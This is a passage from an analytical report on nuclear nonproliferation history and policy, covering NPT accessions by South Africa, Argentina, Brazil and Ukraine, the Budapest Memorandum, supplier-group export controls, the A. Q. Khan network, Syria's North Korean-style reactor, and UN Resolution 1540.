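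Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had already accepted its main practical obligations. According to ABACC (2017), the IAEA treated the Quadripartite Agreement as meeting the treaty's safeguards requirement, so neither country had to negotiate a new agreement. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Costa links their accession to a wish for credibility and commercial integration in the 1990s.

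Mutual inspection let each government reassure the neighbour it worried about most without first accepting a status it resented. That makes ABACC an attractive model for India and Pakistan, but no one has copied it. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls it the world's only bilateral safeguards agency and describes Argentina and Brazil as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) also contrasts them with South Asia, because their competition never became an arms race. Argentina and Brazil also had no nuclear arsenals to hide from each other's inspectors.

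### What Ukraine received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, the third-largest stock in the world. Ukraine had physical possession of them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons and join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states.

Belarus and Kazakhstan joined fairly quickly, but Ukraine's parliament held out for better terms. Under a January 1994 deal with Russia and the United States, Ukraine would get reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for the dismantling. In November parliament approved accession on condition that the nuclear powers gave security guarantees in a legal document, as the OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* recounts.

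Ukraine got that document on 5 December 1994, the day it joined. In the Budapest Memorandum, whose text the UN published as *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States made six commitments:

1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. to refrain from the threat or use of force against it;
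3. to refrain from economic coercion;
4. to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, except in reply to an attack it made alongside a nuclear-armed state;
6. to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If one signatory invaded with conventional forces, the others had promised only to consult. Even the commitment to seek Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons was weaker than it looks, because Russia can veto such action.

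Russia broke the first two commitments by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in February 2022. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014, twenty years late and after Russia had seized Crimea.

Opinion on the bargain has changed with events. Ash Carter, a former American defence secretary, told a Harvard Belfer Center conference marking the agreement's 25th anniversary that Ukraine had made "the right choice". Five years later, the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) said the decision still haunts Kyiv.

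Keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine. It was poor and newly independent, and would have had to gain control of the weapons and maintain them while withstanding pressure from Moscow and Washington. Russia might also have attacked sooner. But other governments will judge the bargain by what happened, and any holdout considering disarming in return for written assurances now has a clear example of a signatory ignoring them.

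### Would the same conditions move India, Pakistan or Israel?

New leadership, a weaker threat and a wish for trade or international standing recur in these cases, though not in all of them.

| State | New leadership | Main threat reduced | Trade or standing from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes, as a new state | No | Yes |
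| India | Often, with no change of policy | No | Little |
| Pakistan | Often, with no change of policy | No | Some |
| Israel | Often, with no change of policy | Partly | Little |

A change of government is not enough to make a state give up nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have all changed governments many times and kept the bomb. In South Africa, de Klerk belonged to the same party as his predecessor, so the important change was that he saw no use for the weapons.

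The reduced threat looks more important. Stumpf concluded that outside pressure can help only up to a point and that regional tensions must ease first. He expected the same to hold in the Middle East, South Asia and the Korean peninsula. The rivalries that led India and Pakistan to arm have not eased. Israel kept its arsenal after making peace with Egypt and Jordan, so easing some threats has not been enough while others, above all Iran, remain. Ukraine disarmed while still facing its main threat, Russia, and relied on written security assurances. Its experience makes it harder to persuade other states to do the same.

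South Africa gained considerably from joining the treaty. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, the IAEA's General Conference readmitted South Africa after 12 years, and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the country entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters, in 1995. But such rewards work only if a government expects them. Stumpf recalls that officials saw no point in joining while apartheid lasted, because they believed other countries would shun South Africa anyway. India has less to gain, since the exporters agreed in 2008 to trade with it even though it remains outside the treaty. Pakistan would like similar access, but not if it had to face India without a bomb.

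These comparisons draw on only a few states, and most of the evidence about motives comes from participants, who had reasons to present their decisions favorably.

### Did the treaty cause these choices or record them?

The order of events supports the view that joining the NPT formalised choices governments had already made. Argentina and Brazil had renounced nuclear explosives and opened their facilities to inspection years before they joined. A speaker in the ABACC proceedings said that the Quadripartite Agreement largely overshadowed Argentina's commitment to the NPT. After the threat to South Africa receded, de Klerk ordered the country's nuclear weapons destroyed, and it then joined the treaty.

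However, South Africa's decision to disarm could still have depended on its plan to join the NPT afterwards. Stumpf writes that de Klerk asked for the dismantling plan "with the aim of acceding to the NPT", and South African officials had discussed accession with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union during the 1980s. De Klerk told parliament that the benefits would have been impossible without accession. He was defending his policy, but the record confirms that South Africa returned to the IAEA and that the United States ended its nuclear sanctions. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, weighs security incentives, organisational politics and international pressure as explanations. The treaty could have influenced the decision through international pressure, even if security incentives made disarmament possible.

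The treaty most clearly influenced how states disarmed. Without it, de Klerk could have scrapped the bombs and kept the uranium in an uninspected store for a successor to use. Membership required a full inventory and regular inspections, which made the decision harder to reverse in secret. In Ukraine's case, the treaty defined a status, that of a non-nuclear-weapon state, which Russia and the United States could both insist on. The evidence from Argentina and Brazil is weaker because ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement would have provided the inspections anyway. Statistical studies of the whole membership also struggle to isolate the treaty's effect, because the states most willing to join are often those least likely to want a bomb.

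## Restricting supplies: the export-control groups

India, Pakistan and Israel rejected the treaty's terms, but all three relied on foreign goods to build up their nuclear programmes. Supplier governments can restrict such purchases through export controls, which are national laws that require their own companies to obtain a licence before shipping certain goods. These controls work even if the buyer has signed no agreement, but a buyer refused in one country can try another.

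### India's test and the first trigger list

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water, which allows a reactor to use natural uranium. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the supplier groups based largely on British archives, explains that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. India had promised both suppliers to use their goods peacefully, and maintained that it had. A month after the test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974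 Initiative* (2014).

Article III of the treaty already required safeguards on nuclear exports, but it did not list the equipment covered. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) describes how fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger as chair, to work out what the article covered. This Zangger Committee wrote a "trigger list". A member's sale of any listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards on that item.

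The list covered materials and equipment but left out technology, such as plant designs. A bigger problem was that France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and took no part in the committee. In March 1974, two months before India's test, an American government committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards.

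### France's terms for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Kissinger decided in August 1974 to seek a wider agreement among exporters. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries, and he chose the latter. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. West Germany would come only if France did, and American officials expected the same of Japan.

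French officials were worried about proliferation too, but they did not want to join what developing countries would see as a cartel. Their foreign minister asked for assurances, which Kissinger gave in April 1975, a week before the first meeting in London. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts members had already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. American officials accepted that consensus would limit the rules to what the least willing member would agree to.

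By the end of November 1975 the seven governments had agreed on guidelines for what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to the NSG's *Why was the NSG created?*, they adopted the Zangger trigger list as an annex and extended it to some kinds of technology. Buyers now had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, so they could no longer excuse a test as peaceful. They also had to protect the goods against theft, accept safeguards on them and give assurances about passing them on. Sellers agreed to show restraint in exporting plants for enrichment or for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent fuel.

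The members could not agree on whether safeguards should cover the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme. Canada wanted sellers to insist on comprehensive safeguards. British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would go along if France did. France refused, because the condition would amount to imposing the treaty's obligations on states that had rejected it, as France itself had. Britain suggested a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but no compromise satisfied everyone.

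A holdout could therefore still buy an inspected power reactor and run an uninspected one beside it. George Vest, the American official who reported to Kissinger on the talks, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development. In 1978 the United States went further on its own, passing a law that made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear cooperation. Miller and Scheinman write that the law ended such cooperation with India.

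### Pakistan's purchases in Europe

The group held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not hold another until 1991. Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal to accept comprehensive safeguards. The Carter administration had also turned its attention to reprocessing, with some success, as France agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan.

But Pakistan was already pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had given it centrifuge designs from URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and in 1975 he returned to Pakistan to run the programme. He used his contacts among URENCO's European suppliers to buy equipment. Most of what Pakistan bought was dual-use, meaning it had industrial as well as nuclear uses, and the trigger list did not cover it.

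As early as 1976, British officials had information that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, electrical devices that have many industrial uses and include some types suited to centrifuges, but they had no forum in which to raise it. An official in the Department of Trade doubted that controls would work and worried that they would harm other trade, but in October 1978 he accepted that there was no other practical option. Britain then asked five countries that it believed made such inverters, and six more that it thought could, to adopt controls as well. It did not approach others that might have been able to make them, including China, India, Israel, South Africa and the Soviet Union. One reason was a fear that Moscow would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer to itself.

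Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so the British control came too late to prevent this. Stewart thinks the suppliers group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting, even without agreement on comprehensive safeguards. That is plausible because the British needed two years and a round of separate approaches to cover a single item. But a member worried about its trade could have blocked a common list, and the centrifuge designs had left Europe before the group first met.

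### New tools after Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 prompted exporters to resume meeting. They met in The Hague that March and set up a working group on dual-use goods, whose proposals they adopted in Warsaw in April 1992. Since then the NSG has had two sets of guidelines, which the IAEA publishes.

| | Part 1 guidelines | Part 2 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants | Dual-use items, such as some machine tools and high-strength metals |
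| Adopted | 1975 | 1992 |
| Main test for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states | Comprehensive safeguards, since 1992 | No use in nuclear explosives or uninspected fuel-cycle work, and no unacceptable risk of diversion |

A buyer can get around a fixed list by ordering a slightly different item that is not on it. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or its government has warned it, that the item may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. A presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) includes these controls among the contents of Part 2.

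When a member government refuses a licence for a dual-use item, it sends the other members a denial notice, and they consult that government before approving essentially the same sale. This is meant to stop one member from undercutting another's refusal and taking the business.

Simple arithmetic shows what these notices are worth. Suppose n countries can supply an item and each would refuse a suspicious order with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that every one of them refuses is

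P(all refuse) = qⁿ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 95 per cent for each of the eleven countries that Britain approached about inverters. If they decide independently, the chance that all eleven refuse is 0.95¹¹, or 57 per cent, so a buyer who tries them all has a 43 per cent chance of success. If the first refusal led all the others to refuse, the buyer's chance would fall to 5 per cent. Denying an item to a determined buyer is therefore close to a true weakest-link problem, which is also why a capable supplier outside the group, which receives no notices, can do so much damage.

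The NSG has no penalty for a member that ignores its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding under international law, and each government applies them through its own licensing system. Because the group works by consensus, it cannot condemn a member over that member's objection.

The United States is now testing how much the guidelines restrain exporters when breaking them carries no penalty. In 2011, members tightened the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, after what World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* describes as seven years of impasse. The United States had led the campaign for stricter safeguards on such sales, but in July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium to 20 per cent and does not require it to adopt an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control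 Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) argues that this risks weakening the credibility of the rules Washington had championed. Signing the agreement does not transfer any enrichment technology, but other exporters will find it harder to refuse their own customers similar terms.

### The 1992 rule and the states it cut off

The Warsaw meeting also settled the argument over comprehensive safeguards. Members agreed to make significant new nuclear sales to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted such safeguards. Most members had already adopted some version of this policy, and France had decided to join the treaty, so its old objection no longer held.

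The rule added no new obligation for ordinary treaty members, which already had to accept such safeguards under Article III. It mainly affected states outside the treaty, and Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, writes that it effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel. To buy a power reactor, each would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors. None did, and the cut-off applied to all three until the group exempted India in 2008.

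Two exceptions allowed members to make some sales on safety grounds and to honour existing contracts, though they were supposed to bring these contracts into line as soon as possible. By 1994 the exceptions had led to concern among members about Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India.

### China's reactors at Chashma

China took full advantage of the exception for existing contracts. It joined the NPT in 1992 but did not join the suppliers group until 2004. In between, it could sell Pakistan a reactor under item-specific safeguards without breaking any commitment, because the treaty requires safeguards only on the goods supplied.

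China built four power reactors at Chashma, on the Indus in Pakistan's Punjab province. The first began supplying power in 2000. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the other members about its contract for a second, and they accepted it. China's plans for a third and a fourth became public around 2010, and Chinese officials defended them as part of a cooperation agreement that predated China's membership. American officials replied that China had not mentioned any further reactors when it joined and would need an exemption from the group. China never obtained one but finished both reactors, which started up in 2016 and 2017.

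The agreement's text was not public, so nobody outside the two governments could check the Chinese claim. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), a May statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the country's nuclear export controls as stringent. All four reactors are under IAEA safeguards, which limits the direct danger. The harm was to the 1992 rule, because one member supplied Pakistan with what all of them had undertaken to withhold. The United States also had little leverage over China by then, because it had persuaded the group to exempt India two years earlier, and Pakistan and China could both ask why only one holdout should benefit.

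Some important suppliers, including Namibia, one of the world's main uranium exporters, are still outside the group. Windhoek Express' *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that Namibia's cabinet planned to use the IAEA's general conference in September 2025 to lobby for membership. Namibia belongs to the NPT, so it must already require safeguards on its sales, but joining the group would add the stricter conditions of the 1992 rule.

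### Missiles and other military technology

A bomb is more dangerous if a state can put it on a missile, and a separate group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), restricts trade in missile technology. Seven Western governments founded it in 1987. Its strictest rules cover complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, roughly the weight of a simple warhead and the range at which a missile becomes a strategic weapon. Members apply a strong presumption against such sales and judge less sensitive parts and materials case by case.

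The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use technology. It followed CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could veto one another's exports, whereas each Wassenaar member decides on its own licences. As Sood points out, the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar are all informal arrangements not based on a treaty.

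### How much time denial buys

A refused sale holds up a nuclear programme only until the buyer finds another seller or learns to make the item at home. If s is the time needed to find another seller and h the time needed to make the item, then

delay ≤ min(s, h)

If a state would need two years to find another seller and six to make the item itself, a refusal delays its programme by two years at most. Better cooperation among exporters can increase that delay, but only up to six years. Denial notices, catch-all rules and wider membership all make it take longer to find another seller. They have little effect on how long domestic production takes, which depends on the buyer's own engineers.

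In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the American nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp used the history of the gas centrifuge to argue that many states could build a basic one without foreign help. The early designs were fairly simple, small teams had developed them with the tools of the 1950s and 1960s, and industrial skills have spread a great deal since. If Kemp is right, each refusal to supply equipment delays a program less than the one before, and a state that has learned to make its own is no longer constrained by export controls and may start selling to others. Kemp concludes that policy has to address the reasons governments want the bomb.

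India's record supports much of this argument. After 1974 it lost most of its foreign suppliers, but it designed and built a larger research reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985 and gave it another source of weapons plutonium. The controls hurt its civil programme more than its weapons programme. India has little good uranium ore, and in the years before the 2008 exemption its power reactors ran well below capacity for lack of fuel.

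Other research suggests that outside supply still matters a good deal. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that states receiving sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan, for example, used designs and parts from Europe to get centrifuges working about three years after Khan's return, and would surely have needed longer without that help. The finding does not prove that denying assistance is equally effective at preventing acquisition, because governments that badly want a bomb also try hardest to get help.

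Nuclear weapons projects have become slower. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen. Far more of the later projects also failed. The timing fits the growth of export controls, but Hymans puts most of the blame on poor management by leaders who interfered with their own scientists. The two explanations are hard to separate because a badly run project depends more on imports and so suffers more when exporters refuse to sell.

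On this evidence, controls probably delayed most programmes by some years and made them considerably more expensive, with the largest effect on states with weak industries. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the average effect. The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. A few extra years can be decisive in cases like Argentina and Brazil, which changed governments and lost interest in a nuclear rivalry before either had a bomb. The delay achieved less in the case of India and Pakistan, which were still enemies when it ended.

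### The groups today

The NSG has 48 member governments and the Zangger Committee has 39. The NSG decides by consensus, a rule France obtained in 1975, so any member can block a decision. Its members include Russia and Ukraine, which have been fighting each other since 2014.

The group has nevertheless kept working on technical matters. Its 34th plenary met in Cape Town in July 2025, fifty years after its founding. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, records that members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and "exchanged perspectives" on the geopolitical situation. They also amended the control-list entry for turboexpanders, which cool gas, and the IAEA published the revised lists in April 2026. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement by Ambassador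 Francisco Tropepi* (2026), members had finished a five-year review of the arrangements for enrichment technology a year before the Cape Town meeting and decided not to change them.

Small amendments like these keep the lists useful as industry changes. Political questions, such as whether to admit India and Pakistan, are harder. Both have applied to join, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the group has turned them down each time because they are not in the NPT.

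Wassenaar covers technology that changes faster, so deadlock does more harm there. It still meets, and *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records its most recent meeting in Vienna in December 2025. But members have struggled to agree on new controls since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology without waiting for consensus. A smaller group can act faster and without a Russian veto, but buyers it refuses can try any country outside it that is able to supply the technology.

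## Stopping outsiders from arming others

Export controls restrict what an outsider can buy, but an outsider that can make centrifuges or reactors can also sell them, and the nonproliferation treaty does not forbid it to. In two well-documented cases, Abdul Qadeer Khan and his partners supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with Pakistani centrifuge technology, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor. All four customers belonged to the treaty when their deals began, so they broke its rules by buying in secret.

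### The Khan network

Khan first assembled his suppliers and middlemen to equip Pakistan's own enrichment plant. *AQ Khan Redux*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute in London, explains that he then used the same network to sell nuclear technology for profit.

His first major deal took place in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy, a British website. Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs, but Iran struggled to build machines from them. It came back in 1993 for centrifuges and parts, and dealt with the network on and off until about 1999. Those purchases became the basis of its enrichment programme at Natanz. Iran needed help even after it had the designs, although Kemp may be right that many states could eventually build a basic centrifuge unaided.

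North Korea probably gave Pakistan ballistic missile technology in exchange for nuclear technology. Robert Nelson of the Council on Foreign Relations says Pakistan made this trade in the council's *NONPROLIFERATION*, a question-and-answer page about the network. Khan admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, which denied buying it.

Libya's order in the mid-1990s was much larger. Muammar Gaddafi's government wanted a nearly complete enrichment plant and also bought warhead designs. To fill the order, the network commissioned new parts from ordinary engineering firms. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that investigators in Libya identified about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the component it could make. The best known was SCOPE, a company in Malaysia. A South African branch worked on a system to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New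 Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no strategic export law, and SCOPE said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Weak controls were only part of the explanation, since South Africa had joined the suppliers group in 1995. The work was split among several countries, so no licensing office received an order that looked like a centrifuge plant.

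American and British intelligence agencies watched Khan for years before they acted. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that Khan's network sold Libya warhead plans at least 18 months after the agencies had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and had named Libya as a suspected customer. One argument for waiting was that an early arrest would have warned the other dealers, but nobody can recall a weapon design once a buyer has copied it. Swiss investigators later found warhead designs on network members' computers.

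In October 2003 American and Italian authorities intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from SCOPE to Libya. Two months later Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure probably hastened that decision, but Libyan officials had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, well before the ship sailed.

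Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest until a court freed him in 2009, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Musharraf had reasons to be lenient. The Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) notes that many Pakistanis revered Khan as the "father of the bomb". A trial might also have implicated senior officers. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and accepted the pardon. Courts elsewhere were not much stricter. A South African court suspended the sentence of one of Khan's main partners there, and three Swiss members of the network convicted in 2012 had already served their time.

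Pakistan's official story, that A. Q. Khan acted alone, is hard to believe in full. The dealings with North Korea coincided with missile purchases that Pakistan's army wanted, and Khan said in 2008 that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. But he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and no public evidence settles how much successive governments knew.

### A North Korean reactor in Syria

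North Korea's government dealt directly with Syria's. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008), American intelligence officials said they thought North Korean nuclear specialists had begun working with senior Syrian officials as early as 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, and in 2005 they had signs of a joint project in the eastern region of Deir ez-Zor. They found a large building there on satellite images, but could not tell what it was for until they obtained photographs of the inside in spring 2007.

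The photographs showed a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core. The officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. The pattern of tubes for the control rods and fuel resembled the one at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. The officials also had a photograph, taken in Syria, of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of the Syrian atomic energy commission, and evidence of a cargo from North Korea that had probably gone to the site in 2006.

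Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria blew up the remains that October, buried them and denied that a reactor had ever existed. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

In 2024 President Bashar al-Assad let inspectors take samples at the site, which showed that uranium had been present (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new government agreed to give the agency unrestricted access. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material, which inspectors had to tear down walls to reach (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The store held about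 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The agency confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction and that its fuel came from a plant in Syria (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that Syria had intended to use another location partly for "planned reprocessing activities".

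The amount of fuel is consistent with the American account. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium and can produce roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and in 2008 the officials judged that the Syrian reactor was about the same size. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the Syrian reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said the intentions of Syria's former government "cannot be judged", The Jerusalem Post reported.

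The IAEA's board closed the Syrian case by consensus on 9 September 2026 (Murphy (2026), *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). North Korea's role remains less certain than the reactor's existence. In 2011 the agency's own information pointed to North Korean help, but Grossi said he had no instructions to look into it further, according to Zappei and Colborne (2026), *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*. The public evidence for North Korean help therefore still comes mainly from American intelligence, though the reactor's match with Yongbyon is hard to explain otherwise.

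North Korea faced few consequences for its nuclear help to Syria. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the Bush administration said it was convinced that North Korea had given this help, but six months later it took North Korea off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep disarmament talks going.

### Four different records

The four outsiders have behaved very differently as suppliers.

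| State | Best-documented nuclear supply | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, warhead designs to Libya | How much the government knew |
| North Korea | Help with Syria's reactor | The full extent of that help |
| Israel | No proven transfer of a weapon or weapon design | Whether it offered warheads to South Africa |
| India | No known government sale of enrichment, reprocessing or weapon technology | Help to Iran by retired officials, leaks through public tenders |

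The main allegation against Israel concerns South Africa under apartheid. In 2010 the writer Sasha Polakow-Suransky published South African records of 1975 meetings at which the two governments discussed the sale of Israeli Jericho missiles. One record mentions the "correct payload", which Polakow-Suransky takes to mean nuclear warheads. Shimon Peres, Israel's defence minister in 1975, denied making such an offer, and no sale of warheads followed. Polakow-Suransky also describes a later exchange of South African uranium for Israeli tritium, a gas that can increase a warhead's yield. South Africa made the uranium for its six bombs itself, and their simple design did not need tritium, so any Israeli help was probably not decisive. The IAEA's investigation left out foreign suppliers, so it does not rule out such help.

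India calls its nonproliferation record impeccable. In the half century that India has had the technology, nobody has shown that any Indian government sold another country the means to make a bomb. Critics point to smaller failures. In 2004 the United States imposed sanctions on two retired heads of India's nuclear power company for allegedly helping Iran. India denied the charge, and Washington lifted the sanctions on one the next year. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in 2006 that India's public tenders for centrifuge parts revealed sensitive design details to anyone who requested the documents. Critics also cite India's use of a Canadian reactor for its 1974 test, which broke a promise India had made as a buyer but is weak evidence about its conduct as a seller. On this evidence, India's record is flawed but far better than Pakistan's or North Korea's.

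Being outside the treaty evidently does not turn a state into a supplier. Pakistan wanted missiles and North Korea wanted hard currency, and each had few other ways to get what it wanted. Pakistan also gave one scientist extraordinary freedom. India and Israel had less need to sell. This explanation is a guess based on only four cases, but it suggests that an outsider's finances and its control over its laboratories deserve as much attention as its legal status.

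Supply can also pass through more than one outsider. The warhead papers that Libya handed over included Chinese text and probably came from a design that China gave Pakistan in the early 1980s, when neither country had joined the treaty.

### Resolution 1540 binds everyone

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, so the resolution applies to all four outsiders. Pakistan, then an elected member of the council, voted for it. The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) sets three main duties, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles or drones that could carry them:

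1. States must not support non-state actors that try to get such weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or transfer them.
3. They must account for and guard related materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit, brokering and finance.

Resolution 1540 does not require anyone to join the NPT and leaves treaty members' rights and obligations unchanged, which made it tolerable to the holdouts. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that India still disliked the Security Council making law for the whole world and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Yet Pakistan passed a new export-control law in September 2004, and India passed one in 2005. Pakistan also needed to repair its reputation, and India was negotiating a nuclear deal with Washington, so the resolution was only part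 of the reason.

In *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, international law professor Masahiko Asada compares the resolution with the older supplier groups. Unlike the groups' guidelines, the resolution binds every UN member, and it covers the transit ports that smugglers use. But it sets no deadline, so a state that has done nothing is not technically in breach. It requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them or listing the goods to control. Malaysia, where SCOPE had made the centrifuge parts, did not pass a strategic trade law until 2010.

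States report on their progress to the 1540 Committee, which is made up of the Security Council's members. By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* names the other eight. Seven are African states with little or no nuclear industry, and the eighth is North Korea.

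The reporting rate makes compliance look better than it is. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee has no mandate to judge whether a state complies or to impose sanctions, and the table it keeps for each country records whether a law exists but not how well officials enforce it. Thomas Wuchte, who coordinated American policy on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, calls the committee "a facilitator rather than an enforcer" (Wuchte (2024), in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*). He thinks this approach won it wide support, and that the best measure of its success is that non-state actors apparently have no such weapons. That is weak evidence, because no non-state group is known to have had a nuclear weapon before 2004 either.

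The committee's work is also slow. It approved a voluntary guide to export controls in September 2025, more than 21 years after the resolution. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032.

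The resolution's definition of a non-state actor is a deeper limitation. It covers a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The first two duties therefore cover dealers like Khan if he acted alone, but might not if his government had approved his sales. Neither duty covers a deliberate sale from one government to another, like North Korea's to Syria. The duty to keep effective export controls still applies, but a government that has decided to sell will approve its own export.

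### The Proliferation Security Initiative and its limits at sea

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the So San, an unflagged ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The boarding was lawful because the ship appeared to be stateless, but the United States had no legal authority to keep the missiles and let them go on to Yemen. The following May President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments promise to stop suspicious shipments. It is not a treaty and has no headquarters or budget. More than 100 governments, including Israel, have endorsed its principles, but India, Pakistan, North Korea and China have not.

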